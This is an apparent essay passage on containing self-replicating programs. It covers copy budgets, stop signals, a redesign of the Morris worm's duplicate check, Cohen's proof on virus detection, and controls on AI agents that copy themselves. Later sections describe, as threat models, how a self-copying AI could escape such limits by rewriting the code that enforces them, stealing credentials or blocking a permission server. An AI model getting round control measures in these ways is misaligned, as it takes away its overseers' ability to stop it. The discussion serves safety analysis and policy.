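Permission that expires lets the maker respond sooner, by an amount that depends on how long each permission lasts and whether copies can reproduce in the meantime. If a permission lasts 24 hours and new copies inherit their parent's, a worm that doubles every hour could grow nearly 17 million-fold after the maker stops renewing permission, given enough machines. One that doubles every 3.3 days, as in the estimate for an AI-directed worm, would grow by only 23 per cent. The maker can prevent this growth by requiring fresh permission for each new copy.

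In *Computer Viruses* (1987), the computer scientist Fred Cohen described an extreme version of this from his 1983 experiments. He carried out every infection by hand, on a shared Unix computer whose administrators had agreed to the tests. The virus still gave him full control of the system in all five attacks, in less than half an hour on average. So requiring strict permission does not always make a replicator useless, at least on one computer with an operator at the keyboard.

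With a stop signal, by contrast, copies that receive nothing keep running. *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, by the virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev, proposed protecting such signals with digital signatures. The program would contain a public key for checking signatures, and only the person in charge would hold the private key needed to make them. Signatures would have addressed Morris's worry about false messages without making any copy immortal. But the signal would still have had to get through a clogged network, and Morris would have had to be willing to send it.

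Stopping every copy at once can also cause trouble. After a test on 120 Altos at PARC, all the machines had to reload their usual memory test from the same server, which could not handle so many simultaneous requests. Shoch and Hupp therefore made each machine wait a partly random time before restarting.

A designer can cap the total number of copies without counting them. Suppose the first copy starts with a budget of 1,000, and each copy gives part of its budget to every new copy it makes. A copy with a budget of one cannot reproduce. The budgets never add up to more than 1,000, so there can't be more than 1,000 copies, even though no copy tracks the others. If someone disconnects a cable in the middle of the network, as in Shoch and Hupp's example, the budgets across both halves still total at most 1,000. When a copy crashes, its budget is lost.

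The budget approach would fail if someone restored a machine from a backup made before its copy had spent its budget. It also requires a maker willing to let the program die out. A limit on generations is weaker, because the number of copies could still triple with every generation until they reached the limit, as in the USB example. Cohen described a limit that host computers could enforce, in which each piece of information carries a counter that rises by one whenever users share it, and the information becomes unusable once the counter passes a threshold.

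### Redesigning the check of 1988

Most of the flaws in Morris's check disappear if it follows a simpler procedure:

1. Before doing anything else, a new copy tries to take over the port.
2. If it fails for any reason, it quits at once.
3. If it succeeds, it keeps the port for as long as it runs.

The operating system can give the port to only one program at a time, so if ten copies arrive together, one gets it and nine quit. The redesign has no exchange of numbers that could time out, and no handover between copies. In the original, a newcomer that won the toss waited five seconds before trying to take the port, and any copy that arrived in that gap could find no program listening. Eichin and Rochlis also noticed that Morris's code asked the system to let programs share the port, perhaps in case the old listener had not finished quitting. The redesign has to leave that request out.

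With these changes, each machine should have one lasting copy, but it would still spend time handling new arrivals. Spafford's chronology mentions a machine at the University of Chicago that logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell in seven and a half hours, about 30 an hour. If each attempt had delivered a copy that took 30 seconds to assemble and reject, the machine would have spent a quarter of its time on them.

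The new check would not protect machines that could not run the worm's main program, because the check was part of that program. The short program that fetched the rest of the worm ran on several other types of computer and, as Eichin and Rochlis found, loaded them down too.

The worm would also still spread to every machine it could enter and stay until people removed it. A budget would limit this, particularly if each attempted infection used some of it, because the worm would then disturb only a limited number of machines. A stop date two days after release would end the infection without Morris having to act. These are large improvements, but the worm would still break into computers without permission.

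Morris may not have wanted such a worm, because any administrator could have blocked it by running a program that occupied the port. But if he only wanted to expose weak security, a few hundred copies that were easy to stop would have done it just as well. In that case, he gave up a good deal of safety for persistence he didn't need.

### What testing can settle

Testing would probably have exposed several of Morris's errors, but it can't show that a replicator is safe to release. If a program runs *n* times without a particular failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be 1 per cent, so a worm that reached 100,000 computers might fail on 1,000 of them. To be confident of no more than one failure on average, its maker would need about 300,000 clean runs.

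Testing assumes that the test machines resemble the ones the program will reach, but Bontchev pointed out that a virus can reach types of system that did not exist when its author wrote it. Failures in how copies interact are even harder to test for, because they may appear only when there are many copies. Shoch and Hupp found one that a test of a single segment could not have revealed. When a connection worked in only one direction, two segments could end up with different lists of the worm's members, and one of them would search for an unnecessary replacement.

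Stuxnet's makers probably tested their work carefully. Symantec thought they would have needed a replica of the plant's control equipment and perhaps six months' work by five to ten main developers, plus managers and testers. Yet the June 2009 version infected its first known computer only about 12 hours after it was compiled, if the clocks were right, though they may have tested nearly identical code earlier. They could have used a replica of the plant to test the sabotage, but would have learned little from it about how employees of a dozen companies exchange USB drives.

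### What Cohen proved

A maker could try to prove, rather than test, that a program will stay within its limits. Cohen's 1987 result is too narrow to show that this is hopeless, though people sometimes read it that way.

Suppose a program *D* could examine any program and always determine correctly whether it is a virus. Cohen describes another program, *C*, that runs *D* on *C* itself. If *D* classifies *C* as a virus, *C* infects nothing; otherwise, *C* infects another program. *D* is wrong in both cases, so no such *D* can exist.

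Cohen did not count worms as viruses, because they do not modify other programs. But the argument also works for worms if *C* copies itself to another computer instead. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review such results and list other problems that no program can solve in every case, including detecting behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off. So no tool can inspect every possible program and reliably find the ones that will change their behaviour on a particular date.

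The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every program. It allows one that rejects any program it cannot verify as safe, which would never approve a virus but would also reject many harmless programs. Cohen wrote that "any particular virus can be detected by a particular detection scheme". One of his example viruses marked infected files with the number 1234567, so a program could refuse to run any file with that mark, although an attacker could then change the mark. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that people should look for solutions that work well in practice.

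The proof also allows a maker to check one particular design. *C* is hard to judge because Cohen built it to do the opposite of what the procedure checking it predicts. A maker can choose a program that is easy to check, such as one that uses the budget rule. Anyone can confirm without running the program that a first copy with a budget of 1,000 can never lead to more than 1,000 copies, because copying divides the budget and never adds to it.

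Such a proof holds only if every computer runs the code as written. It would not cover a copy corrupted in transit, as probably happened at PARC, or one that someone had edited. It is also much less useful for an AI system that controls its own copying. People can check the ordinary code around a language model, but nobody can yet work out from the model's billions of learned numbers what it will do in every situation. If the model can rewrite the code that enforces the budget, the proof no longer applies.

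### The debate over beneficial worms

Cohen was also the best-known advocate of useful viruses. His 1987 paper describes one that asks for the user's permission, compresses a program to save disk space and attaches itself so it can decompress the program later. He cited studies suggesting that it could save more than half of the space programs took up. He later offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus, and had not awarded the money when the web page *Are There Good Viruses?* reported the offer.

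Bontchev's 1994 paper sets out the case against the idea. He had asked members of an online forum why they disliked it, and sorted their answers into twelve objections. Some apply mainly to viruses that alter other programs, since their changes can break those programs or leave the user without technical support. Others apply to any replicator. Its maker cannot control where it goes or easily fix a bug in copies that have already spread, and an attacker can turn it into something harmful.

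A virus that asks permission before infecting a program can still cause problems. Bontchev imagined one on a hospital computer interrupting an urgent task to ask, with no operator there to answer. He also described Cruncher, a real compression virus that let users agree to all infections in advance but gave them no way to refuse them all. He thought refusal should have been the default.

Cohen's later, more careful proposal was a program that would spread through a network and do maintenance such as deleting temporary files. It would enter only computers where an administrator had placed an invitation file, and copies that did too little work would die. Bontchev agreed that removing the invitations would easily shut the program down. But the program checked only the file's name, and the computers could not distinguish a genuine copy from an altered one. He also saw no need for the program,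 since each computer could delete its own temporary files on a schedule.

I think this objection about need is the hardest to answer. If administrators have invited a program, somebody can usually send it to them directly. Copying from machine to machine is most useful when the maker lacks a list of the machines, a connection to them or permission, and it is also hardest to control in those cases. Bontchev's best example of a beneficial virus was a system that updated antivirus software whenever a computer logged in to a company network. In its simplest form, a central server does the copying, so the updated computers are not replicators.

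The worms at PARC are a better example, because they had to keep running when individual machines failed. Bontchev wrote that crashes had forced Shoch and Hupp to stop their experiments, but they reported that the later worms ran reliably. Shoch and Hupp had permission, a single network and a way to stop every copy.

Welchia had none of these. In August 2003, while a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows, someone released Welchia to enter computers through the same flaw, delete Blaster and install Microsoft's repair. This presumably made some computers safer. But Welchia sent so many messages in search of new targets that it disrupted networks, including the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps, and its stop date was more than four months away. Its good purpose did not reduce the traffic, and infected machines elsewhere could still disrupt a network whose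 own computers had already been repaired.

Someone may be tempted to release a counter-worm again if AI-directed worms persist on devices whose owners never update them. The case for one would be stronger then, since there might be no other way to reach those devices, but its maker would have the same difficulty testing and stopping it.

### Weapons that stay on target

Military planners have a related problem when they want a program to damage one target and nothing else. Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin studied cyberattacks that had stayed on target to learn why they did, and what technical and policy rules would keep future weapons from being indiscriminate. In *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, Dave Aitel (2016) objected to a draft of their paper, which they published in 2017. He thought their use of the term "cyber weapons" for both spying and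 attack made the whole argument harder to follow.

Aitel's distinction matters more for judging harm than for judging spread. A spying program and a destructive one can copy themselves in the same way, and Stuxnet did some spying and some damage. Spread depends more on whether the attackers can reach the target themselves. The people who attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 could, so they did not need a program that searched for its target by entering other computers. Attackers who can do this can avoid most of the problems described here by not using a replicator.

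### Releasing AI systems that can copy themselves

A company that deploys AI agents may want them to copy themselves for the same reason Shoch and Hupp did, so that work continues when a machine fails. It then faces a conflict like Morris's. If copies must renew their permission to run, the company can stop them, but a fault in the permission server will also stop them. After one expensive interruption, its engineers may let copies continue whenever the server does not answer. Copies would then no longer stop by default, and anyone could defeat the limit by blocking the server.

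The limit is stronger if it controls something the copies need. A cloud provider can cap how many machines a customer may start and issue passwords that expire. An agent that relies on a model run by another company can run only while that company allows it, even if the agent changes its own files. These controls can also fail, since an agent might steal another customer's password, but they don't depend on each copy keeping its own limits intact.

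A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this kind of control. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and 99.9 per cent deleted it on request, ten copies would remain, and anyone with one could make more. The developer can forbid harmful uses in a licence and train the model to refuse them, but someone with the weights can ignore the licence and try to train the refusals away. They can just as easily delete a stop date or permission check from the accompanying software.

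Still, publishing weights differs from releasing a worm because the weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and most people want them for ordinary work. People can keep private data on their own computers, adapt a model to their needs and, because published weights can't be recalled, go on using it after its developer has withdrawn it. Safety researchers benefit too. Guan and colleagues built their test worm on an open-weight model, and their results are useful to people who defend networks.

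A publisher can also argue that one more model adds little danger when equally capable weights are already public. This is a good argument for models that are no better at spreading than the existing ones, but it does not apply to the first model that is clearly better.

It is hard to judge which models those are, because tests before publication cannot include tools that people write afterwards. Guan and colleagues' worm got much of its ability to copy itself from such tools. A model could therefore fail a replication test when its developer publishes it and pass a year later with the same weights. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can respond to the new result, while one that has published it can only warn people.

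Policies so far have mostly treated self-replication as something to watch. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI made "autonomous replication and adaptation" a research category rather than a tracked category, which would have set thresholds for safeguards. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act lists self-copying models among the possible risks of general-purpose AI. The act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and its exemptions for open-source models do not cover those it classes as posing systemic risk.

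Boudry's proposed ban on releasing agents that can reproduce goes further. How much useful software it would rule out depends on what counts as release. A ban on letting agents copy themselves onto computers without the owners' permission would rule out very little, since Bontchev's objection about need applies to them too. A ban on publishing any model that can copy itself in a test would rule out much more, because the skills involved, such as moving files and installing software, are ones people want in a useful assistant.

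A developer could offer access to a model near that line through its own servers for some months before deciding whether to publish it. Outside researchers could try to build replicators with it, and the developer could still cut off access if they succeeded. The delay would hold back users who need to run the model themselves, and it would offer little protection if a competitor published an equally capable model in the meantime.
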